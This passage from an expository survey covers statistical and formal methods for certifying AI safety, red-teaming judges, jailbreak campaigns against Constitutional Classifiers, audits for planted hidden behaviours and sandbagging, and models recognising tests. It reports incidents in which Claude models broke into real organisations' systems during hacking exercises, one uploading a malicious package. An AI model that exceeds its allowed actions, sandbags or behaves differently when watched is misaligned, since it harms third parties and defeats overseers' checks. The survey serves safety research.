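Many of the other bounds were far smaller, the lowest being about 4 × 10⁻³⁴. A bound that small has no practical meaning, since nobody will ever draw enough responses to see harm at that rate. A bound above zero is not surprising in itself, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, including every harmful one, unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens. The bound matters only if it exceeds a rate that somebody has reason to care about.

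The check also determines what the bound means. In one experiment, a response counted as harmful if it named any of three software tools. One such response warned that breaking into other people's networks is illegal, then listed Scapy, a general-purpose networking tool. The bound is sound for the probability of naming any of the tools, but some experts would not call that response harmful.

The method of Nazeri and colleagues gives only a lower bound on harm, so it can never prove a prompt safe. Wadhwa and colleagues compared their own implementation of this method with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, with roughly the same budget. On the toxicity task, BEAVER certified 47 prompts as risky for one model and 8 for another, while the method of Nazeri and colleagues certified 20 and 6. A prompt counted as risky if harm occurred in more than 10 percent of responses, so the comparison does not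 show which method is better at finding the rare harm that Nazeri and colleagues were looking for.

### Regions inside a guardrail classifier

A guardrail classifier is a separate model that reads prompts or responses and blocks those it scores as harmful. Verifying one requires a formal definition of the set of harmful texts it should catch, which nobody has. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the set using the list of numbers that the classifier turns each text into just before calculating its score. Each list is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic texts through three classifiers they had trained, the largest based on a model with 8 billion parameters. They drew boxes around the resulting points and asked whether the classifier would flag every point in each box.

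They verified only the last step, which converts a weighted sum of the numbers into a score. The lowest score in a box is always at a corner that is easy to calculate, so the method never returns "unknown". It found violations for all three classifiers, both with one large box and with several smaller ones.

A violation inside a box may not correspond to any text. Suppose a classifier flags a text when x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive, and the known harmful texts are at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The classifier flags both, since each gives 1. But the smallest box around them also contains (0, 0), which gives −1 and is therefore a violation. Kezins and colleagues have no way to turn a point back into text, so they cannot test whether a violation corresponds to a real text.

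Running the classifiers on the original texts did reveal real failures. Some toxic texts scored as low as 0.002, far below the thresholds. The single large box encloses all of those texts, so it was bound to contain a violation. Testing the texts alone would have exposed the same weakness and shown which texts caused it.

A successful proof for a box would not have established much more. A box built for the largest classifier from 9,900 of the toxic texts contained only 23 of 100 new ones, so a certificate would not have covered the rest. For the classifier based on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, more than 40 percent of the harmless test texts fell inside the box, so flagging the whole box would block them too. A user also has to run the classifier to find out whether a particular text lies in the box, and that already gives the score.

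Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped probability distributions to the toxic points and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag. The table compares these figures with the share of 100 toxic test texts that each classifier flagged at the same threshold.

| Classifier based on | Share of the fitted distribution flagged | Share of toxic test texts caught |
|---|---|---|
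| BERT | 55% | 86% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100% |

The test results somewhat overstate the classifiers' performance because Kezins and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same texts. Even so, the calculated share is higher than the test result for one classifier and much lower for the others, so it is not a reliable bound on how much real toxic text a classifier catches. Lowering BERT's threshold raises both figures to 100 percent, but the classifier then flags 59 of the 100 harmless test texts.

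### Certified attention in GPT-2

Transformers use attention heads to combine information from different parts of a text. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on, and the weights add up to 1. Researchers often describe what a head does by looking at its weights on a few texts. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to prove that a head's largest weight stays on the same token even if each number representing the input changes by up to ε.

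The method gives tighter bounds than interval propagation or CROWN partly because it uses the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. The ranges alone don't show that the first weight is larger than the second, because both could be 0.5. But the third weight is at least 0.2, so the first two add up to at most 0.8. Since the first is at least 0.5, the second is at most 0.3, and the first is larger by at least 0.2.

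The next table shows how often each method certified that the top token stays the same. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and GPT-2 medium has 355 million. As in earlier comparisons, an attack gives an upper limit on how often the token actually stays the same.

| Model and layer | ε | Interval propagation | CROWN | New method | Upper limit from the attack | Unknown with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
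| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 52.3% | 43.5% | 70.2% | 72.7% | 2.5% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 26.9% | 0.2% | 47.9% | 78.1% | 30.2% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 10.7% | 0.8% | 41.1% | 90.9% | 49.8% |

In the first layer, the new method settles nearly every case. The second layer is harder because its input is the first layer's output. The method replaces the first layer with a linear approximation around the original text. For GPT-2 small, it tracks 128 of the 6,144 directions in which the input can change and covers the rest with a general allowance. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to this allowance. CROWN does worse than interval propagation because its bounds become extremely loose when it works backwards through the calculation of the weights.

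The second-layer results for the new method are also not certificates in the strict sense, because Zhang and colleagues estimate the error of the linear approximation from samples and multiply it by a safety factor. They also prove an upper limit on that error, but on a small test model it was at least 75 times the sampled estimate, so using it would probably leave many more cases unknown. An attack found no wrong certificate in 450 tests, but that does not make the estimate sound.

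The first-layer results do not depend on this estimate, and they distinguish two heads that earlier researchers had grouped together because both attend to repeated names. With ε at 0.0005, one head provably kept its top token on all 60 test sentences and the other on only one. Since the bounds are nearly exact in this layer, most of the difference probably comes from the heads themselves.

For GPT-2 small's final output, the method certified on 45 of 50 texts that the most probable next token would remain more probable than the 19 tokens ranked after it. When the comparison covered all of the roughly 50,000 other tokens, the method succeeded on 20 of the 50 texts. Both figures also rely on the sampled estimate.

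### Larger models, one layer at a time

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study the replacement networks that researchers use to interpret language models. A replacement network imitates part of a layer using features that people can label, such as "mold growth". If it imitates the layer poorly, the labels may describe something the model is not doing. Ladner and Althoff verify each layer separately, in models with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters.

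Ladner and Althoff build the set of inputs by rewording a sentence in several ways, recording the model's internal numbers at one layer for each version, and drawing the smallest box around them. They then calculate how far the replacement can differ from the layer within the box, and which features must stay among the 20 most active. In the sixth layer of GPT-2, they could prove this for only two or three of the top 20 features.

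The result for each layer is a lower and an upper bound on the largest difference, so there is no count of unknowns. An attack gives the lower bound by finding a difference of that size, and the verifier proves the upper bound. For an early layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the median bounds were 0.055 and 0.225 when one word was replaced by a synonym. They were 0.187 and 1.935 when another language model had rephrased the whole sentence, so the ratio of the upper bound to the lower rose from about 4 to about 10.

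The proven limit depends heavily on the size of the box. For the sixth layer of GPT-2, widening the box from 0.01 to 0.1 in each direction raised the median proven limit from 11 to 320. The boxes around the reworded sentences typically extend about 0.7 in each direction. Training the replacement network to be easier to verify cut the proven limit for those boxes by about 90 percent.

These proofs do not yet combine into a proof about a whole model. Each box comes from internal numbers that Ladner and Althoff recorded, and they have not proved that the numbers for other rewordings stay inside it. They propose to fix this by proving that every output of one layer falls inside the box for the next. In the sixth layer of GPT-2, the boxes they can handle are still about five times too small for this.

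### The distance to a claim about a model's behaviour

Someone who deploys a chatbot wants to know how it behaves on prompts nobody has tried. BEAVER cannot check every prompt, because it takes about two minutes on each one and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰³ prompts of 20 tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore test a random sample of prompts and use statistics to generalise from it. With 95 percent confidence, at least 42 percent of the prompts in their privacy collection are risky for every model they tested. This figure does not apply to other attacks or to ordinary use, because the collection combines 50 requests with variations on a single set of adversarial instructions.

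Unknown cases make the estimate a lower bound on the share of risky prompts. On the coding task, the smallest model had 103 risky prompts out of 300 and 143 unknown ones, so the true share in that sample could be anywhere from 34 to 82 percent.

Proofs about small changes do not necessarily cover other texts either. In the attention experiments, values of ε between 0.001 and 0.002 correspond to only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest replacement token. A region that small contains no other text, so a certificate for it does not cover what happens when a user changes a word. The property may be false in a region large enough to include such changes, in which case no certificate is possible. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's most probable next token 21 percent of the time.

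Length is another obstacle, because BEAVER's search grows rapidly with the length of the response. For long inputs, *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) makes some progress with small state-space models, which read text using a memory of fixed size. One of its certificates covers any number of repetitions of a passage, even if every copy contains different small changes. The certificate assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not cover a deployed network that rounds its numbers.

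Certificates of unsafety are easier to extend to a whole model than certificates of safety. If a developer claims that a model gives acceptable responses at least 90 percent of the time on every prompt, BEAVER can refute the claim by proving that one prompt is risky. Proving that a prompt is safe supports the claim only for that prompt, with the same sampling settings and limit on response length.

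## Red teaming of language models

Unlike formal searches for counterexamples, red teaming usually has no specification, so it relies on a judge who can miss harmful outputs or flag harmless ones. Red-teamers can send a language model any text, in any language and over any number of turns, so nobody can work out what share of possible inputs they have covered.

Red teamers often don't write down a rule for judging the responses. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own. In their own experiment, a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two automatic judges flagged the story as violent, while two others treated it as a joke.

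### How often judges are wrong

Wan and colleagues ran a standard attack on two older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, and collected 1,040 responses. The first author read them all and counted 48 as successful attacks. Eight automatic judges, drawn from the papers in the review, then assessed the same responses. The table shows the results for four of them.

| Judge | Successes missed, out of 48 | False alarms | Total successes reported |
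|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 68 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 65 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 33 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 58 |

OpenAI Moderation reported 58 successes, only ten more than the human count, but 45 of the 58 were false alarms. Its false alarms and misses partly cancel out, so the overall success rate makes it look much more accurate than it is. Most of its misses were responses to requests for misinformation, which is not one of its categories. It also classifies the response without using the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

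Such errors can change which model looks safer. The human labels gave 22 successes against Llama-2 and 26 against Llama-3, which is no real difference. The HarmBench classifier counted 23 and 10, and OpenAI Moderation counted 18 and 40. One person assigned all the human labels, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements about what counts as harm.

False alarms do the most damage when real successes are rare. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the share of reported successes that are genuine as

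πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ),

where π is the share of attempts that really succeed, η is the chance that the judge flags a real success and φ is the chance that it flags a harmless response. For judges that look for typical phrases, the paper puts η at about 0.9 and φ at about 0.3. If 50 of 1,000 attempts really succeed, such a judge flags 45 of them along with 285 harmless responses, so only 14 percent of its reported successes are genuine. The paper describes a case of this kind, in which most of the reported successes were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

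*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines responses that one judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. People labelled 6,642 of them and, by the paper's counts, found 5,205 harmless, so 78 percent of the flags were false alarms. (The paper prints the 78 percent beside the harmful responses, which contradicts its own counts.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than chance on average. Judges should do better on ordinary output, because selecting only flagged responses removed most plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. The study cannot show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the responses it passed.

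An attack that makes many attempts can be counted as successful only because the judge makes mistakes. One attack in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless responses, it will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000, even if all of them are harmless. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

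Getting a model to produce harmful content may reveal little about how dangerous it is. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears and rarely measure what people could do without the model. They propose dividing people's performance on a task with the model by their performance with ordinary tools such as web search. If 20 percent of participants complete a task with web search and 22 percent with the model, the ratio is 1.1, so the model adds little even if it answered every question it was supposed to refuse.

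### What a run of clean tests establishes

Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs and a tester draws n of them independently. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5 percent of the time, we set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. This limit is 0.57 percent for the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used prompt set, and 0.1 percent for 3,000 prompts.

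"95 percent confidence" means that a model with a failure rate above the limit would produce a run with no failures less than 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 percent chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what was known beforehand.

The bound covers only failures that the judge would detect. The HarmBench classifier detected 27 of the 48 successes in the experiment above. If it detected the same share elsewhere, 520 clean results would limit the true failure rate to about 1 percent instead of 0.57 percent.

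The tests must also be independent, and prompts written from the same template usually are not. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction that divides the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 2 percent. Kaur, who works at the company lab APIsec Research Labs, treats this correction as an approximation.

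Finally, the bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Kaur compared two popular sets of test prompts with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Finding no failures on these sets is therefore weak evidence of safety in ordinary use. The comparison does not show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks, because Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks.

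### Attackers who adapt

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards. A test with 3,000 random prompts will miss all such prompts 97 percent of the time, and the tester will then report a failure rate below 0.1 percent. But an attacker chooses prompts deliberately, and after each refusal can change the request and keep whatever brought the model closer to answering. The 0.1 percent limit therefore can't be used to predict how often such an attacker will succeed.

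Testers can hire people to attack the model in the same way, but they cannot then count each prompt as a separate trial. As Kaur explains, an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last response, has run one trial. A second independent trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information. For so few trials, the approximation 3/n is too rough, and the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The chance that another similar trial would succeed could still be as high as 95 percent after one failed trial and 45 percent after five.

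### Thousands of hours of red teaming

Anthropic red-teamed Constitutional Classifiers, a system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. As Willison reported in 2025, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that worked on all ten, but nobody found one.

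If we treat each participant as a separate campaign, the chance that another similar person would succeed is at most 1.6 percent. This is useful, but among 1,000 such people, 16 might still succeed. Participants spent only about 16 hours each on average, so the figure does not cover a well-funded group that works for months.

The definition of success matters as much as the hours spent on red teaming. A participant who got detailed answers to nine of the ten questions would have counted as unsuccessful. This disappointed Willison, because an attack that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed worrying gaps. Grading each answer also involved choices. Under the instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the judge checks an answer against a list of topics, and the answer must cover a minimum number of them.

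The campaign also tested a prototype that refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the work, reports that an updated version refused far less often and was about as robust on synthetic tests. The 3,000 hours of testing are therefore direct evidence only about the prototype.

Later attackers had more success. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that more than 3,700 hours of human red teaming had produced one fully successful attack on the defence, and that an automated attack had since succeeded too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the defence. The institute, its US counterpart and the research group FAR.AI have red-teamed versions of this successor.

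A failed attack is easier to interpret if the report states how much effort went into it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, reports finding no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. This does not suggest that either model is secure against an attacker with a larger budget. The UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that one took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other, but it has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

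### How far one result can move belief

Kaur asks how much a single result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two possibilities, that a model's failure rate is p or that it is half of p. A result changes the odds between them by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one divided by its probability under the other. For n clean tests, the ratio in favour of the lower rate is

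[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]ⁿ.

With 520 tests and a p of 1 percent, the ratio is (0.995/0.99)⁵²⁰, or about 13.7. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the tests should now give the lower one a probability of 93 percent. If p is 0.1 percent, the ratio is only 1.3 and the probability rises from 50 to 56 percent.

If exactly one of the n tests fails, the ratio is

½ × [(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹.

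The factor of ½ appears because each test is half as likely to fail under the lower rate. A ratio below 1 favours the higher rate. The table gives both results for 520 tests.

| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 1.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.2 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
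| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

Kaur concludes that a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure when p is above about 0.13 percent, and weaker when p is below that. The mathematics is correct, but the main example, in which p is 1 percent, is misleading. Both results favour the lower rate in that example, because we would expect more than one failure at either rate. Kaur acknowledges this later in the paper. The two results favour different rates, with the clean run being stronger evidence, only when p is between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent, and neither result changes the odds much in that range.

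Another problem with the first row is that a clean run of 520 tests would happen only 0.5 percent of the time if the failure rate were 1 percent, and only 7 percent of the time if it were 0.5 percent. Anyone who saw a clean run should therefore suspect that the true rate is lower than both, as the 3/n bound already suggests.

The crossing point also depends on the choice to compare p with half of p. If the alternative is a model that fails 100 times less often, a clean run outweighs a single failure only when p is above about 0.45 percent. These comparisons apply to claims about failure rates, and one confirmed failure still refutes a claim that the model never fails.

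Kaur derives a limit on what any benchmark can show about rare failures. Moving the odds by a factor of two takes about 1.39/p clean tests, and a factor of ten takes about 4.6/p. If a benchmark can have at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean run cannot move the odds even twofold when p is below about one in 72,000. Kaur assumes the maximum of 100,000, and a tester who can use ten times as many prompts can study failures that are ten times rarer.

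Judge error makes very large tests harder than this calculation suggests. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged 6 of the 992 responses that the human reader did not count as successes. At that rate, 100,000 tests would produce about 600 false alarms, but only one or two real failures if the true failure rate were one in 72,000. People would have to check every flagged response, and they would still not see the failures that the classifier missed.

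Kaur suggests using better attacks instead of more prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If the campaign still succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models but also against 85 percent of acceptable ones, the factor drops to 0.15/0.1, or 1.5. To measure the real percentages, testers need models they know to be unsafe and others they know to be acceptable.

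### Searching for planted behaviours

Researchers can train a bad behaviour into a model and then ask auditors who do not know what it is to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench*, where they gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

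The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if another model judged at least one guess correct. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of investigations. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0 percent.

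The detection rate depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, it was highest, at 51.3 percent, for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It was lowest, at 22.2 percent, for models that had learned it from example conversations and then gone through the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

The agent's success rate also varied between behaviours. With chat alone, it found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. When it could also read summaries from a separate auditing program, it found the habit of agreeing in 41 runs, but the concern for animal welfare in only 37. The summaries made some behaviours harder to find because the agent relied on them too much and explored less on its own.

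These detection rates are probably too high for a real audit, where an auditor would have to investigate all ten guesses, most of them wrong. Behaviours planted by narrow training may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. But Haiku 4.5 was a small model even at the time, and a stronger auditor would probably find more.

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the experiment does not show how often an auditor would accuse a normal model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested for both false accusations and missed cases of sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The team gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

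After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three normal models. They then spent another 80 person-hours with permission to train the models and found the sandbagging model they had missed. This brought them to two correct out of five, the same score they would have got by labelling every model as sandbagging.

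Training on a single correct answer always restored a sandbagger's hidden ability. But it sometimes improved the normal models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues stress that they studied too few models to estimate error rates. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier game in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

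### Models that recognise a test

The 3/n bound and measured detection rates assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but a model that can recognise a test might behave differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

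Li and colleagues measured what models can recognise when asked, which may differ from what they notice unprompted or act on. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of test recognition across 37 open models and found that only one of 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. A model that does well on one measure may therefore do badly on another. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it studied distinguish internally between tests and real use in at least some layers.

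A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation methods refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that the effect depends on how a model interprets the test, so removing every sign that the model recognizes it is not a reliable goal.

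Even if a model recognises only some tests, its failure rate in testing can be much lower than in real use. Suppose a model fails on 1 percent of requests in real use, but recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.1 percent. It will pass 520 tests without a failure 59 percent of the time, whereas a model that never recognised a test would do so only 0.5 percent of the time. More tests of the same kind would only give a tighter bound on the failure rate in testing. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

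### A real violation with a disputed cause

A model can also mistake real life for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that everything they attacked was part of a simulation.

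Nobody disputed that the break-ins had happened, but in September Anthropic revised its explanation of them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The assessment also added a fourth incident that the first search had missed. Anthropic now attributed the behaviour to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning about whether the environment was real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

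In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed individual pieces of evidence from the incident to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1 percent of cases.

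Researchers also reran the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, with extra signs that the environment was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still acted outside the exercise just as often, in about 45 percent of runs. This counts against an honest mistake, because a model that was only mistaken should have become more cautious. With one line stating plainly that the target was on the public internet, however, the model abandoned its original route in every run, although in 22 percent it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. This result fits an honest mistake better, but it also fits a model that ignores inconvenient evidence until it can no longer explain it away.

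The other methods were less conclusive. The model's answers about its beliefs changed with the wording of the question, and it admitted possible harm twice as often when told its answer was private. Tools for reading its internal activity gave only weak evidence. Anthropic also relied on AI judges to classify many of the outputs and could not check them all by hand.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. Anthropic calls this reckless, although the instructions had not listed which systems the model could attack. Großmann argues that harm alone cannot show that a system was misaligned, and that people must judge the system against a goal they fixed beforehand. Nobody had fully specified the goal here. In a separate incident, an internal research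 model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so the original transcript alone would have given too favourable an impression.

Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company later simulated the Mythos 5 incident. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did this only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the result does not show what they would do on the real internet.

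The remedy depends on the cause. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but isolation does not change how a model behaves when it has internet access for a legitimate reason. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

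## Combining certificates, unknowns and failed attacks

Suppose a team checks an image classifier on 1,000 cases, each with its own specification. A verifier certifies 600 of them, an attack finds counterexamples for another 100, and the other 300 remain undecided. If the certificates and counterexamples are all correct, between 100 and 400 cases (10 to 40 percent) are unsafe.

To estimate where in that range the true figure lies, the team needs the attack's detection rate, d. If d is 80 percent, the 100 violations are about 80 percent of the total, so about 125 cases are unsafe and 25 of those are among the undecided. If d is only 40 percent, about 250 cases are unsafe and 150 are undecided. In general,

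unsafe cases among the undecided ≈ violations found × (1 − d)/d.

This is only an estimate. Even if d is exactly 80 percent, the number could easily be 15 or 35 by chance instead of 25. Given the counts, a rate far below 25 percent is also unlikely, because it would imply more than 300 hidden violations.

Measuring an attack's detection rate on easy cases leads to an underestimate of the number of hidden violations. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 cases are unsafe, of which 100 are easy and 50 are hard, and the attack finds 95 percent of the easy violations and 10 percent of the hard ones. It finds 95 + 5 = 100, and leaves 5 easy and 45 hard violations among the undecided cases. A team that used the 95 percent rate from easy cases would expect about five hidden violations, but there are 50. Running the attack again with new random starts would find only about nine of them, because most of the remaining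 violations are hard.

### One undecided case

The same reasoning applies to a single undecided case. Let p be the probability that it is safe before anyone runs the attack. If the case is safe, the attack always fails, because there is nothing to find. If it is unsafe, the attack fails with probability 1 − d. The attack can therefore fail in two ways, with probabilities p and (1 − p)(1 − d), and the case is safe only in the first. So

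P(safe given no attack succeeded) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

With p = 0.9, a failed attack with a detection rate of 0.8 raises the probability to 0.9/0.92, or 0.978. A failed attack with a rate of 0.1 raises it only to 0.909. If the developer thinks the two rates are equally likely, their average of 0.45 gives 0.942.

The value of p has to account for the verifier's "unknown". If 125 of the 1,000 cases are unsafe, 87.5 percent of all the cases are safe, but only 69 percent (275 of 400) of those the verifier could not certify are safe. With p = 275/400 and a detection rate of 0.8, the formula gives 0.917, which matches the counts, since 275 of the 300 undecided cases are safe. With p = 0.875, it would give 0.972, which is too high because it ignores the verifier's failure to find a proof.

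### When a certificate may be false

Bugs and rounding errors can make a certificate false. If 1 percent of the 600 certificates are false, six more cases are unsafe and the range becomes 106 to 406.

For a single certificate, let a be the chance that the verifier certifies a safe case and e the chance that it certifies an unsafe one. Then

P(safe given a certificate) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)e).

With p = 0.9, a = 0.6 and e = 0.01, this probability is 0.998. Now suppose the cases are so hard that the verifier certifies only 5 percent of the safe ones, while its bug still produces certificates for 1 percent of the unsafe ones. The probability falls to 0.978, the same as after a failed attack with a detection rate of 80 percent. A certificate is weaker evidence on problems where valid proofs are rare, so a tool that certifies cases no other verifier can is worth double-checking.

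Running the attack on the 600 certified cases is an easy way to check the certificates. If the attack detects 80 percent of false certificates, it would miss both of two false certificates only 4 percent of the time, so finding none gives more than 95 percent confidence that there is at most one. If it detects only 10 percent, there could be as many as 28 at the same confidence level. These calculations need the attack's detection rate for violations that a faulty verifier overlooks, which may be especially hard to find.

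### Joining claims

A safety argument usually needs several claims to hold at once. The result for two claims depends on their individual answers as follows.

| First claim | Second claim | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Proved | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Violated | Proved, unknown or violated | Violated |

A single violation makes the joint claim false. If there are no violations but at least one answer is unknown, the joint claim is unknown. The claim that the classifier is safe in all 1,000 cases is therefore false, and the claim that it is safe in the 900 cases without a counterexample is unknown.

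Unknowns add up quickly when a system has many requirements. If a verifier has a 95 percent chance of proving each of ten true claims, and its failures are independent, it has only about a 60 percent chance of proving all ten.

Claims joined by "or" follow different rules. Suppose a car has two obstacle detectors and is safe if, on every input, at least one of them works. A proof that one detector always works is enough. But a counterexample for each detector does not refute the claim, because the detectors may fail on different inputs. Refuting it takes a single input on which both fail.

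When the claims concern rates, their failure rates can be added. If one requirement holds in at least 99 percent of runs and another in at least 98 percent, both hold in at least 97 percent. The failures need not be independent, because the sum covers the worst case, in which the two failures never occur in the same run.

### Proving part of the input space

A verifier that cannot certify a whole specification may still certify most of it, and an attack then only has to search the rest. In the network with a narrow dip, from the section on counterexample search, violations cover 4 millionths of the input range, and 100,000 random points all miss them about 67 percent of the time. Suppose a verifier first divides the range into 100 equal pieces and the dip lies inside one of them. In each of the other 99, every ReLU is either always on or always off, so CROWN's bounds are exact and it certifies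 all 99. The violations make up 0.04 percent of the remaining piece, so the chance that 100,000 random points in that piece all miss them is less than one in 10¹⁷.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to whole systems with learned parts. The tool describes each component with a contract, which states what the component guarantees under given assumptions. Each piece of evidence gives a lower bound on the probability that a contract holds, and a confidence in that bound. A proof checked in Lean gives a probability of 1. Simulations give a statistical bound, and users can also enter their own assumptions, such as a manufacturer's specification.

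One of their examples is an automatic emergency brake that measures the distance to the car ahead with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle of the three readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer does so if there is no rain or snow. When both are accurate, the middle reading must be accurate too, because it either is one of their readings or lies between them. The proof covers 35 percent of the simulated scenes, and the tool spends all its tests on the other 65 percent. If a proof covers a share q of the scenes and the contract holds in at least a share r of the rest, the combined bound is

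q + (1 − q)r.

With q = 0.35 and r = 0.99, that is 99.35 percent.

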